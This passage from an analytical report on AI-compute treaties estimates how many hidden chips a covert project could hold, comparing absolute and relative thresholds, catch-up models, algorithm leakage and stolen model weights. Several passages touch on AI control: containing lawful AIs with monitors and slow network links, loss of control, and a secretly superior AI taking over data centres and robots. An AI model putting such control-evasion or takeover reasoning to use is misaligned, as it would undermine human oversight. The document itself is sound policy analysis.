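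Nobody knows these times in advance, so a practical threshold would be the stock that gives the defector more than an acceptable chance of getting there first. The Plan A team's estimates take this form. People will disagree about what chance is acceptable. Odds of one in ten might well deter a government that expects severe punishment if caught, but they would not reassure someone who believes a successful project would kill everyone, including its makers. Scher and colleagues would halt AI altogether over odds like these.

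### When published algorithms reach the defector

A covert project can read published research, and the reader who questioned the 14 years also argued that it would therefore have nearly every new algorithm and need to make only the remaining progress itself. The AI Futures Project accepts that some algorithmic progress will leak, and says that limiting the leak is one of its main reasons for raising the frontier through compute. Some advances are also hard to copy from a paper, including large collections of training tasks, software designed around particular chips, and methods that work only at large scale. Another reader claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. The reader gave no source for that figure, though the findings of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* point in the same direction.

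While the lawful frontier is rising, publishing better algorithms undermines a relative threshold less than an absolute one. If a new method makes every chip three times as productive, lawful developers and the defector both benefit, and the defector's share of the compute does not change. An absolute threshold would have to fall by two-thirds. The relative threshold loses this advantage when the lawful frontier stops at its ceiling in the mid-2030s, because a covert project would use a better algorithm to catch up with lawful developers, who are not allowed to use it to go past the ceiling.

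Plan A therefore has to slow algorithmic research as well. Some readers doubted that mandatory publication would discourage it enough, since a company could still profit from being the first to use a new method. One commenter reported that a member of the team had largely conceded this on a podcast, saying that regulation would be essential.

Another reader doubted that regulators could enforce limits on algorithmic progress, and imagined an Indian company whose new training data makes its AI subtly smarter. The company's paper is too vague for outsiders to reproduce the work. Academics complain to the American regulator, which opens talks with its Indian counterpart, but by then European and American companies have probably copied the technique. This reader thought such rules could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and had more faith in controlling chips and factories.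 The difficulty is real, because deciding whether a change in training data amounts to a forbidden advance takes more judgment than counting chips.

### If a better method needs far fewer chips

A sudden leap in method would be a more serious problem than a steady leak. If a new design could produce a superintelligence with a few thousand chips, a defector with 0.25% of the world's stock would have far more than it needed. One reader expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm that would make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another asked whether the model allowed for a covert project that rushed to build a brain-like AI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog predicted that analogue computers, which let physical processes do the work that digital chips simulate, would become practical between 2030 and 2035, and claimed efficiency gains of six to ten orders of magnitude for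 some functions. A defector with such machines could have enormous computing capacity without hiding any conventional AI chips.

Plan A might even make a leap more valuable to a defector. Because the plan holds back algorithmic research, it could leave relatively easy improvements undiscovered. A covert project that found one would gain more from it than if companies had already used it.

The team member who replied under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that, historically, sudden design improvements that work with much less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. People have also thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests the problem is hard. They acknowledged that advances in neuroscience might make it easier, and said the worry would be greater if there were reason to expect much more effort to go into such discoveries under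 Plan A.

The plan seems to provide that reason. According to Alexander, from the mid-2030s it would deploy millions or even billions of genius-level AIs to solve AI alignment and "approximately all other problems". The best outcome he describes is a new, more mathematical kind of AI that researchers could prove safe. A workforce that large could find a far more efficient design while looking for a safer one, or supply the missing neuroscience. Monitors would watch these AIs, and regulators might stop a dangerous line of research in time. Still, the historical record is better evidence about the agreement's early years, when humans do most of the research, than about the period when AIs do.

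Secrecy would not fully solve the problem either. A reader of *AI 2040* proposed restricting AI research to vetted scientists, with American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm. Either could secretly run many superintelligences. The agreement would survive only if both governments feared the technology enough to refuse to use it even when the other might.

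### Dangerous without being ahead

Half a million hidden chips could pass proposed compute limits without ever catching up with lawful AI. At the same effective speed as before, they would pass MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 33 minutes and reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, in about 23 days. A purely relative measure does not count this as long as lawful AI remains more capable.

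Measuring by relative catch-up is reasonable if the worry is military advantage, but less so if it is accidents. Alexander says the safety of the lawful top-expert AIs would depend mainly on keeping them contained. They would run in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors. A covert project could not invite foreign auditors, and a government in a hurry might skip other precautions too. The same AI could therefore be tolerably safe in a lawful data centre and dangerous in a hidden one.

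Better lawful AI might help defenders contain the damage from a covert project. But anyone who shares Scher and colleagues' doubts about defensive technology has reason to worry about such a project even if it is years behind the frontier.

The relative measure also assumes that the lawful frontier is safe. One commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argued that people would lose control of millions of highly intelligent AIs however strictly governments regulated them. If so, the lawful data centres would be a greater danger than the hidden chips. The reply to the same objection in the discussion of *AI 2040* was that containment should work up to about the level of top human experts. If it did not, the world would have to stop at whatever lower level of capability it could contain. A defector could also overtake that lower ceiling more easily.

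Plan A treats a relative threshold as workable only for a limited time. Alexander lists the steady improvement of chips and algorithms among the main reasons not to let the agreement drag on. He argues that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, countries that distrust each other can no longer make a reliable agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The plan is to finish the safety work within a decade or two, before that happens.

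## How the tightness of the cap changes the answer

Half a million hidden chips would be a grave breach under MIRI's draft and a tolerable loss under Plan A, partly because the two groups fear different things and partly because the plans set different caps. Moving the cap changes how large the hidden compute is relative to the treaty's frontier, but not its absolute size.

### Where the two measures meet

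Each measure divides a training target by the work that one chip can do in the time available. Let D be the danger threshold and F the training compute behind the lawful frontier, both in FLOP. If a chip performs r FLOP a year and has T years to run, then:

absolute significant quantity = D ÷ (r × T)

relative significant quantity = F ÷ (r × T)

The second line is a simple case of the catch-up formula reconstructed from Plan A. If a defector puts N chips into a single training run and its methods are as good as the lawful developers', it matches the lawful frontier after F ÷ (r × N) years. Its stock is significant if that is sooner than the other parties can detect and stop the run, so T in the second line is their detection time plus their response time. Both lines leave out the compute a project spends on experiments, and the second also leaves out any advance in the frontier.

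Dividing the second quantity by the first removes chip speed and, if T is the same in both, time:

relative quantity ÷ absolute quantity = F ÷ D

If the best lawful AI took a tenth of the compute at the danger threshold, the relative quantity is a tenth of the absolute one, whatever chips the defector has. The two are equal when the lawful frontier is at the danger threshold. The relative measure is stricter under a tighter cap, and the absolute measure is stricter under a looser one. If the danger threshold is far above a tight cap, a defector can exceed the cap many times over without building anything dangerous. It may still seem odd that a tight cap makes the relative measure stricter, because people who want a tight cap tend to argue from absolute danger.

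The crossing point moves if negotiators add a safety margin. With a tenfold margin, the two measures are equal when the frontier is at a tenth of the estimated danger threshold. The crossing point also moves if the two periods differ. Allowing two years for undetected cheating but only one for catching up would halve the absolute quantity without changing the relative one.

### From a tight cap to a rising one

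Modeling a freeze at today's level requires an estimate of today's largest training runs. The commenter on MIRI's draft put them at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which may be out of date. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast of trends in AI computing, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 and that the leading models of 2024 took perhaps 3 × 10²⁶. It forecast that a single site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Because that last figure is a forecast of capacity rather than the size of an actual run, the table below includes both 5 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁷.

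The table assumes one year of cheating and the same effective speed as before, 3.15 × 10²² FLOP a year for each H100. The last column compares the two measures using a hypothetical danger threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP, which makes the absolute quantity about 320,000 chips in every row.

| Training compute behind the lawful frontier | Kind of cap | H100-equivalents needed to match it in a year | Stricter measure, if danger begins at 10²⁸ FLOP |
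|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | tight, as in MIRI's draft | about 32 | relative, by a factor of 10,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | freeze, older estimate | about 16,000 | relative, by a factor of 20 |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | freeze, forecast capacity for 2026 | about 130,000 | relative, by a factor of 2.5 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | cap at the danger threshold | about 320,000 | neither |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | rising | about 3.2 million | absolute, by a factor of 10 |

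A different threshold would shift the crossing point. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, even the lower of the two freezes would exceed it, and the absolute measure would be stricter from the second row down.

MIRI does not think that 320,000 missing chips would be acceptable, though the first row may seem to imply that it does. Scher and colleagues set their ban low because nobody knows the danger threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁸ FLOP, their ban would leave a safety factor of 10,000. Dividing the threshold by that factor gives 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the cap, so both measures then come to about 32 chips. They would differ only if researchers showed that the danger was much further off. The absolute quantity would then rise, while the relative quantity would stay at 32 chips until the parties raised the cap.

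If a treaty freezes AI at the current level, the cap depends on how long negotiations take, because that level keeps rising in the meantime. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the raw compute of frontier training systems grows by a factor of about 3.55 a year. At that rate, the frontier, and with it the relative quantity, would rise almost thirteenfold during two years of negotiations. Starting from 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, developers could reach 10²⁸ in about nine months and 10²⁹ in about two and a half years.

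The danger threshold also moves, but in the opposite direction. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP would fall to 5 × 10²⁶ in less than three years. A cap frozen at 5 × 10²⁶ would start well below the threshold but equal it by then. The freeze keeps the cap below the threshold only if it slows research as well as training.

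### Old models above the cap

If a treaty restricts new training but leaves existing AI in use, the lawful frontier can be higher than the cap, though this report has so far treated the two as one number. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, limits new training to 10²⁴ FLOP but lets people keep using models that took more. If the best of those took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the lawful frontier is 500 times the cap.

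A defector with 32 chips could therefore exceed the cap within a year and still have a model much worse than the ones its rivals use every day. To overtake the lawful frontier in the same time, it would need about 16,000 chips, which is the relative quantity as defined here. Under that definition, the 32 chips matter only as a sign of bad faith or the start of a larger effort.

That start could be important, because 16,000 chips running for a year could carry out 500 training runs at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. None of these runs would overtake the old models directly, but a research team could use them to test new methods, and a better method might let a modest final run do so. A government that tolerated 15,000 missing chips because they could not match the frontier in a year would therefore be allowing a sizeable research programme.

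The difference between the cap and the lawful frontier would also shrink with time. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match an old model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after about five years and eight months. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, and a secret team working alone would probably improve its methods more slowly than the whole field has. But the treaty is intended to last for decades, and a 500-fold lead may not last that long.

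Lawful AI could improve in the meantime without a new large training run. Scher and colleagues note that some recent models do better when they spend more computation on each problem, and see this as an early sign that large training runs may matter less. Parties with many declared chips could have the old models spend more computation on each problem, which a small covert project could not do on the same scale. The lawful frontier could also fall if the parties withdrew an old model that turned out to be dangerous. A defector that had kept a copy would then be ahead without training anything.

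### Raising the cap with chips or with software

Plan A raises the lawful frontier mainly by adding compute. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, estimates that the world's AI compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. In the branch with a Chinese covert project, half a million hidden chips are about one in 400 of the world's stock in 2029. If the hidden stock stayed the same size and the total grew from there as Forethought estimates, the hidden chips would be about one in 40,000 by 2033 and one in 4 million by 2040.

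Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which whoever has the most compute tends to keep the most capable AI, as long as efficiency improvements reach everyone. They conclude that inspectors who cared only about the highest capabilities at a given time might need to watch only the actors with large amounts of compute. In the same appendix, they explain that this would not satisfy someone worried about a fixed capability, because the compute needed to reach it falls over time. They calculate that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode about Plan A, report the claim about relative capability, that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

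Stating the tolerance as a percentage is risky when the world's stock of chips is growing. In 2029, 0.25% of that stock is 500,000 H100-equivalents. After hundredfold growth, the same percentage is 50 million, which could perform about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in a year, over a hundred times the hypothetical danger threshold. A defector with that many chips might still be too far behind the lawful frontier to catch up, so a relative limit would allow it.

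Forethought's main objection concerns the chips that inspectors can see. It compares the declared data centres to dry tinder for an intelligence explosion, which the parties hope to control. In such an explosion, AIs improve AI software so quickly that each generation speeds up the next. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion might take a day.

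By then, according to figures Forethought takes from the scenario, China would hold about 20% of the world's AI compute in declared data centres. That is roughly 800,000 times the compute of the half million hidden chips. A government that decided to break the agreement would have good reason to start with its declared chips. A loose cap therefore makes the hidden stock matter less for a race between countries, but partly because it makes the declared stock matter so much more.

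Forethought leans towards the reverse policy, at least at first, of halting the construction of AI chips and data centres while letting lawful AI improve slowly through better software. In the algebra above, this keeps F steady and lets D fall. Lawful AI becomes more capable, but a hidden chip's share of the world's compute doesn't shrink, because no new AI chips are being built. The relative quantity therefore doesn't grow as it does under Plan A. Better software could also leak to a covert project, which Forethought considers a large drawback. To reduce that risk, it suggests stronger security, methods that work only at large scale, and software tailored so closely to the lawful projects' hardware that it runs badly on anything else.

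It starts with software because that choice would be easier to reverse. Governments could add chips later if software turned out to be the more dangerous route, whereas nobody would want to demolish valuable data centres and factories. The same reasoning applies to the tolerance for missing chips. Parties can safely loosen a strict limit as the lawful stock grows, but tightening a loose one would mean finding chips that they had agreed not to look for.

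### A hundred thousand chips after a shutdown

Kokotajlo's comparison of Plan A with a shutdown of the chip industry keeps the hidden stock at 100,000 chips and changes only what everyone else has. He was answering a reader who wanted the United States and China to destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them, and the lithography machines that print the circuits. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario, he imagined that by 2040 the economy has recovered and talks about restarting AI safely are dragging on. The covert project has made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient since 2030. The project is a few years away from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow within a few more.

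The arithmetic supports him on the size of the effect. In one year, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. They could match a frontier frozen at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, even without better methods. Matching a lawful model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP would take them 32 years, by which time the lawful developers would have advanced further. The lawful frontier doesn't affect how long the project would take to reach the hypothetical danger threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP. That would take a little over three years with the methods of 2030, about four months with methods ten times better, and 12 days with methods a hundred times better.

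These times cover only the final run. In Kokotajlo's story the project is still unfinished after ten years, so most of its effort has gone into research. It would also have to replace chips as they wore out, which would be much harder with the factories destroyed.

A shutdown could push the lawful frontier lower than a freeze would, because old models need chips to run. If the parties destroyed most of their chips, they might have to ration or abandon AI they were legally entitled to use. A defector with a saved model and a few thousand chips could then have better AI than its rivals from the first day.

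The other parties would also be slower to respond in kind. The reader estimated that rebuilding the chip industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, and counted this as a merit of the plan because the race would not restart at once if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own draft, which leaves chips in existence. A country that renounced the agreement might build a superintelligence quickly, whereas without the chips it might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure. Both arguments hold for a country with no hidden chips, but if a country has kept 100,000 of them, the delay applies mainly to everyone else.

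The reader also argued that a lead in AI would be worth less after a shutdown. A covert project with the smartest AI in the world would still have to build robots, factories and more chips before it could dominate anyone, and other governments would notice. Under Plan A, huge data centres and a robot economy would already exist, and a secretly superior AI might find a way to take them over. If so, overtaking the frontier is a poor test by itself, because the damage depends on what the leading AI has to work with. The reader allowed for one exception, an AI capable enough to build invincible weapons in a basement, which is close to what Scher and colleagues fear from any superintelligence.

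Kokotajlo thought a shutdown might be as good as Plan A or better, but said it was not obvious how a detailed model would come out. Another participant doubted that greater fear of AI would remove the temptation to cheat, arguing that governments that thought AI very dangerous would agree on a lower cap and then have the same incentive to exceed it. If so, a tighter cap lets a defector gain the same kind of advantage with fewer chips.

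### When lawful AI is already dangerous

The bottom row of the table describes a world in which lawful AI has passed the danger threshold. This may already be true for some dangers, since MIRI cites AI companies as unable to rule out that their models could help novices with biological and chemical weapons. That does not prove that any model has crossed a threshold, and a treaty might define its thresholds differently. Still, an agreement that froze AI at today's level could leave such models in lawful use.

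It then matters whether a danger shrinks when other people have the same capability. Cyberattacks are the clearest case where it does. A company with the same AI as the attacker can look for flaws in its own software and fix them first, and a defender with more chips can search more thoroughly. A relative measure is therefore reasonable for cyberattacks, at least once defenders have had time to secure their systems.

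Equal capability would also deny a defector much of the economic or conventional military advantage it hoped for. Equality is less reassuring if the AI weakens nuclear deterrence, for instance by making it possible to find and destroy the other side's weapons. If two governments can each disarm the other, each has a reason to attack first. Scher and colleagues list first strikes among the risks of such capabilities.

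Biological weapons are different again, because having the same AI as a terrorist is not enough for a laboratory to stop an epidemic. The laboratory might design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute it. Similarly, the victims of a police state gain nothing from other governments having equally good surveillance.

Equality helps least against loss of control, because each developer adds its own chance of an accident. Suppose that ten lawful developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a catastrophically dangerous AI. The chance of at least one such accident is about 9.6%. If a careless covert project adds a 10% chance of its own, the total nearly doubles to about 18.6%, even though the project isn't ahead of anyone.

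For these dangers, the absolute measure may also have to count the chips needed to run a dangerous model, since a defector who has a copy doesn't need to train one. Scher and Thiergart point out that personal computers could run small models. The absolute quantity would then drop from the 320,000 chips in the table to perhaps only a few.

Much therefore depends on whether lawful developers can prevent their trained models from being copied. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining a model to the data centre where it was trained and perhaps a few others, all closely monitored. If that works, a defector has to train its own version, and the larger figure still applies. Scher and Thiergart warn that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop, and that one government would need a way to check how well another guards against its own insiders.

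## How the capability gap changes the answer

A defector that starts behind the lawful frontier has to catch up before its hidden chips can put it ahead. The algebra for comparing caps left this out by assuming the defector's methods were as good as the lawful developers'. If they are worse, a stock of chips that would be decisive for a defector level with the frontier may be too small to matter for one well behind it.

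In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how long such a party would need. He models two countries, a leader that pauses its AI development and a follower that secretly continues. The leader's paused AI corresponds to the lawful frontier under a freeze, and the follower corresponds to the defector.

### Own research and borrowed progress

Gan's follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. He assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when there is a lot to copy and slow when there is little. In the simplest version:

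follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here G is the capability gap, a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. If it starts at G₀, then after t months it is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Writing u for δG₀/a and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time T*:

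T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at that point.

Gan calculates u from two judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The group thinks China's AI is about four to eight months behind America's, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress, it says, comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A halt would end the supply of new American algorithms and models, so China would slow down as it caught up. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, u is 3.9 and δ is 0.132 a month.

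At those values, the follower would need almost 30 months to close the gap through its own research at a constant speed. Diffusion reduces this to 12 months and helps most early on. The follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

### How quickly the follower could catch up

Gan's full model adds compute that doubles every six months, even during the pause, and AI that gets better at helping with AI research as it improves. He assumes that research speed varies with the square root of compute, so a project needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. He then refits the model so that the follower still starts six months behind and still needs 12 months to catch up.

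That catch-up time applies only if the follower starts cheating as soon as the pause begins. If it complies for a year first, it can catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years it needs only 5.7. The gap is the same size, but the follower has more chips by then. Inspectors who took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too slow if it began a year later.

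The follower also catches up sooner if its research is faster. The table gives Gan's results for followers that are all six months behind. He gives their research speed relative to the leader's, and the second column converts that speed into compute using his square-root rule.

| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Compute that would give its research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at start of pause | After one year | After two years |
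|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 41% | about 18% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| none | 50% | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| none | 100% | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

A follower with the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even without diffusion. Inspectors who knew only that a country was six months behind would therefore not know how soon it could catch up. A country that relies on copying slows down as it approaches the frontier, but one with strong research of its own does not.

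Gan describes the calibration as illustrative, and the numbers shouldn't be read as estimates of what China or any other country could do. Nobody has measured the diffusion share, which the model calculates from the lag and catch-up time Gan chose. The lag is plausible. Kyle Chan, in written testimony for a 2026 hearing of a US House committee on China, said that the best Chinese models trail American ones by "several months or more". The 12-month catch-up time has less support, because no leading country has ever halted. The general speed of AI progress has little effect on the catch-up time. When Gan doubled the time that a full-speed programme would take to get from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts, the catch-up time after two years of pause rose only from 5.74 months to 5.80.

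### Turning catch-up time into a number of chips

Gan's follower secretly restarts its whole research programme, whereas a treaty's tolerance concerns a smaller project that uses only the chips missing from the accounts. Gan doesn't calculate a tolerance, so the arithmetic that follows extends his simple formula and is not one of his results.

Suppose the covert project has a fraction of the compute that the follower's whole programme had when the pause began. It starts from the same capability and benefits from diffusion at the same rate, but its own research speed is the follower's multiplied by the square root of that fraction. With 10% of the compute, the project does research at about 32% of the follower's speed. Dividing u by this relative speed raises it from 3.9 to about 12.3, so the project needs about 20 months to catch up. With 1% of the compute, it does research at a tenth of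 the follower's speed, u is 39, and it needs about 28 months.

A hundredfold cut in compute adds only 16 months to the original 12, because the square root reduces it to a tenfold cut and diffusion reaches a small project as easily as a large one.

If W is the detection time plus the response time, in months, turning the formula round gives:

significant share of the follower's compute = (u ÷ (e^(δW) − 1))²

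With W at 24 months, the tolerance could be at most 2.9%. If the follower's programme used ten million H100-equivalents, the limit would be nearly 300,000 chips. The half a million hidden chips in Plan A's Chinese branch would be below 2.9% only if China's programme had more than about 17 million chips.

The next table applies the same formula to other gaps and response times, keeping the follower's own research speed and the diffusion rate unchanged.

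| Detection plus response time | Gap half as wide | Gap as in Gan's example | Gap twice as wide | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | about 100% | over 100% | 0 |
| 18 months | 4% | 16% | 64% | 0 |
| 24 months | 0.7% | 3% | 12% | 0 |
| 36 months | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0 |

The significant share varies with the square of the gap, because a project facing half the gap can do research at half the speed and still catch up in the same time, which takes only a quarter of the compute. With 24 months to respond, 300,000 hidden chips out of ten million would be a borderline case at Gan's gap. At twice that gap, a party with the same chips would need about 29 months to catch up, so the others would have time to stop it. At a tenth of Gan's gap, it would need about nine months. If a party were level with the frontier, its first secret improvement would put it ahead, so any number of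 chips would be significant on this definition.

Each extra six months of detection and response time also cuts the tolerance for missing chips by a factor of about four to six. If inspectors needed three years instead of two, the treaty could allow only about one missing chip for every 25 it could allow before.

### How much weight the three per cent can bear

The 3% figure depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. Varying the American lead across the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months changes the figure by a factor of almost 30. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the tolerance with a 24-month response is about 9% for an eight-month lead and 0.3% for a four-month lead. A four-month lead that takes a year to close implies that the follower gets 94% of its progress from diffusion, so having few chips would slow it only a little.

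Another assumption is that research speed scales with the square root of compute. If speed were proportional to compute, the tolerance would be about 17%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give compute a larger role. From a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, they derive that growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete must be proportional to growth in compute. But their result is about growth rates over several years, not how fast a small project would work alongside a large one. The square root does fit one other estimate. The AI Futures Project expected a covert project with one chip for every 200 in AI research to need about 14 years for roughly one year's work. The square root of 200 is also about 14, though the match may be a coincidence.

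When declared compute grows, a percentage tolerance is again riskier than a fixed number of chips. Gan assumes that the follower's declared stock quadruples each year. If the treaty kept its tolerance at 3% of the current stock, a covert project that began after one year could have four times as many chips as one that began at the start, and would catch up in about 19 months. One that began after two years would need about 14 months. To keep the catch-up time at 24 months, the parties would have to cut the tolerance to about 0.7% after one year and 0.2% after two. A tolerance fixed at 300,000 chips would need no adjustment while the frontier stayed frozen, unless the project could add chips after it began.

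The simple formula also ignores that better AI speeds up research. This matters little over the gap in Gan's example, because his assumptions make the follower's research only about 14% more productive by the time it catches up. The speedup would matter more over a wider gap, since he assumes research becomes ten times as productive between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts.

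The least realistic assumption is probably that a small project absorbs the leader's knowledge as fast as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that some algorithmic innovations help less at small scale. It compares the compute needed to train small models of two designs, the transformer and the older LSTM, to the same accuracy in predicting text. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolating from such results, the paper estimates that all the innovations it considered had together made training about 3,360 times as efficient at the scale of 2023 models, but perhaps only 20 times as efficient for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took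 less than a tenth of the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1, on weaker chips. Its developers had relatively few chips, but the innovations that helped them most work best at scale.

If a covert project could absorb knowledge only half as fast as Gan's follower, the 24-month tolerance would rise from 3% to about 25%. The formula also leaves out the time needed to train the final model. A project with 300,000 chips could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days, but one with 3,000 chips would need more than five years, however much it had learned from the leader. The formula is therefore probably too strict for very small stocks.

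The formula is also doubtful for countries that are very far behind. It assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of any gap, so a party with ten times the gap of Gan's follower would catch up in 41 months on 300,000 chips, less than twice the follower's time. Gan calibrated the model for a close competitor, and a country without experienced researchers or engineers would probably learn more slowly.

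### If the lawful frontier keeps moving

A frontier is easiest to overtake when it is frozen. Gan also considers a leader that slows down without stopping. If the leader still advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research, the follower never overtakes it, because diffusion stops when there is nothing left to copy. The gap settles at the size where diffusion and the follower's own research together match the leader's pace.

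In Gan's calibration, the leader could manage this by spending about 0.86% of its compute on research, compared with 50% at full speed. A covert project with 3% of the follower's compute would do research much more slowly, and by the square-root rule the leader could stay ahead of it by spending about 0.025%. Even a cap that rises very slowly could therefore make a modest hidden stock insignificant on the relative measure. But the lead might be extremely thin. At Gan's minimum, it shrinks until the leader has almost no time to respond if it has to stop. An agreement that relied on a slow rise would also have trouble if the parties later paused altogether, as they are expected to do under Plan A in the mid-2030s.

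### Stolen models

A defector can also remove the gap by stealing the leader's AI. If it copies the trained model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), G₀ in the formula becomes zero, and so does the tolerance.

The AI Futures Project considers it a serious possibility that China would obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it, because American companies are far from secure against a major state's intelligence services. It suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would. Likewise, if the parties to a treaty freeze AI before they can protect it, the six-month gap they assumed may not exist.

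Inspectors might not notice if a government had stolen a better model. They would presumably judge a country's capability from the models it declared or released, and the government would have good reason to hide the stolen one. A tolerance based on the visible gap could then be much too generous.

Stealing or publishing algorithms has a smaller effect, because the defector still has to train a model. In the simple formula, doubling the diffusion rate would cut the 3% project's catch-up time from 24 months to about 14 or 15. In Gan's full model, improving security enough to halve the diffusion rate lengthens the full follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by 25% lengthens it only to 13.5. He does not compare the cost or feasibility of the two policies. But a treaty that requires companies to publish their research, as Plan A would, gives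 up some of the time that secrecy could add.

### How much compute new methods need

A defector that can't steal methods may be able to invent its own. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, investigated how many chips that takes by listing 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total computation in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

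Many innovations had needed little compute. A quarter needed almost none, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a model. Barnett finds that about half of the list would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The experiments behind the original transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 11 hours. Barnett concludes that limits on compute would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they were very tight. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise finds that restricting hardware could slow progress but wouldn't prevent every gain from better algorithms.

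This is a problem for any tolerance stated in chips. Suppose half of the follower's research speed came from ideas that needed almost no compute. A covert project with a handful of chips would keep that half and, by the formula, catch up in about 16 or 17 months. If the response time is 24 months, even the smallest tolerance would let the project catch up before the response.

That supposition goes further than Barnett's evidence. Half of the innovations need not account for half of the progress, and he counted only the experiments in the published papers, though researchers also run many that fail. He left out most of the later work needed to show that a method still helps at large scale, along with anything developed inside companies that do not publish. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully, so the published experiments may have used more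 compute than necessary.

Among innovations that needed significant computation, the total computation used also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware slightly more than doubled each year. If those trends continue, Barnett expects the typical innovation in 2028 to involve about 1,000 H100s and, where the computation isn't negligible, about 10²⁴ FLOP. The requirements may be growing because the easiest ideas have already been found, but the growth could also reflect researchers using whatever hardware they have.

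In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, his MIRI colleague Scher (2026) accepts that half of the innovations needed only about eight H100s and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But he argues that a project also has to test its ideas at scale, and that the extra compute makes it easier to detect. People in the industry report that many methods look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. The transformer took very little compute to develop, but its advantage over the older design grows with the size of the model. Researchers with eight chips might discover something equally valuable without being able to tell how valuable it was.

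Scher acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows how far a shortage of compute holds back leading AI research. The answer affects small and large hidden stocks differently. A project with eight chips could contribute ideas but would struggle to test them or train a competitive model. A project with 300,000 chips could do all three, and it could also use any idea the smaller project had found. Inspectors might reasonably tolerate scattered small clusters if they had another way to stop the owners from passing their results to a larger project. That would be a limit on research, which counting chips wouldn't enforce.

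### What it means to be ahead

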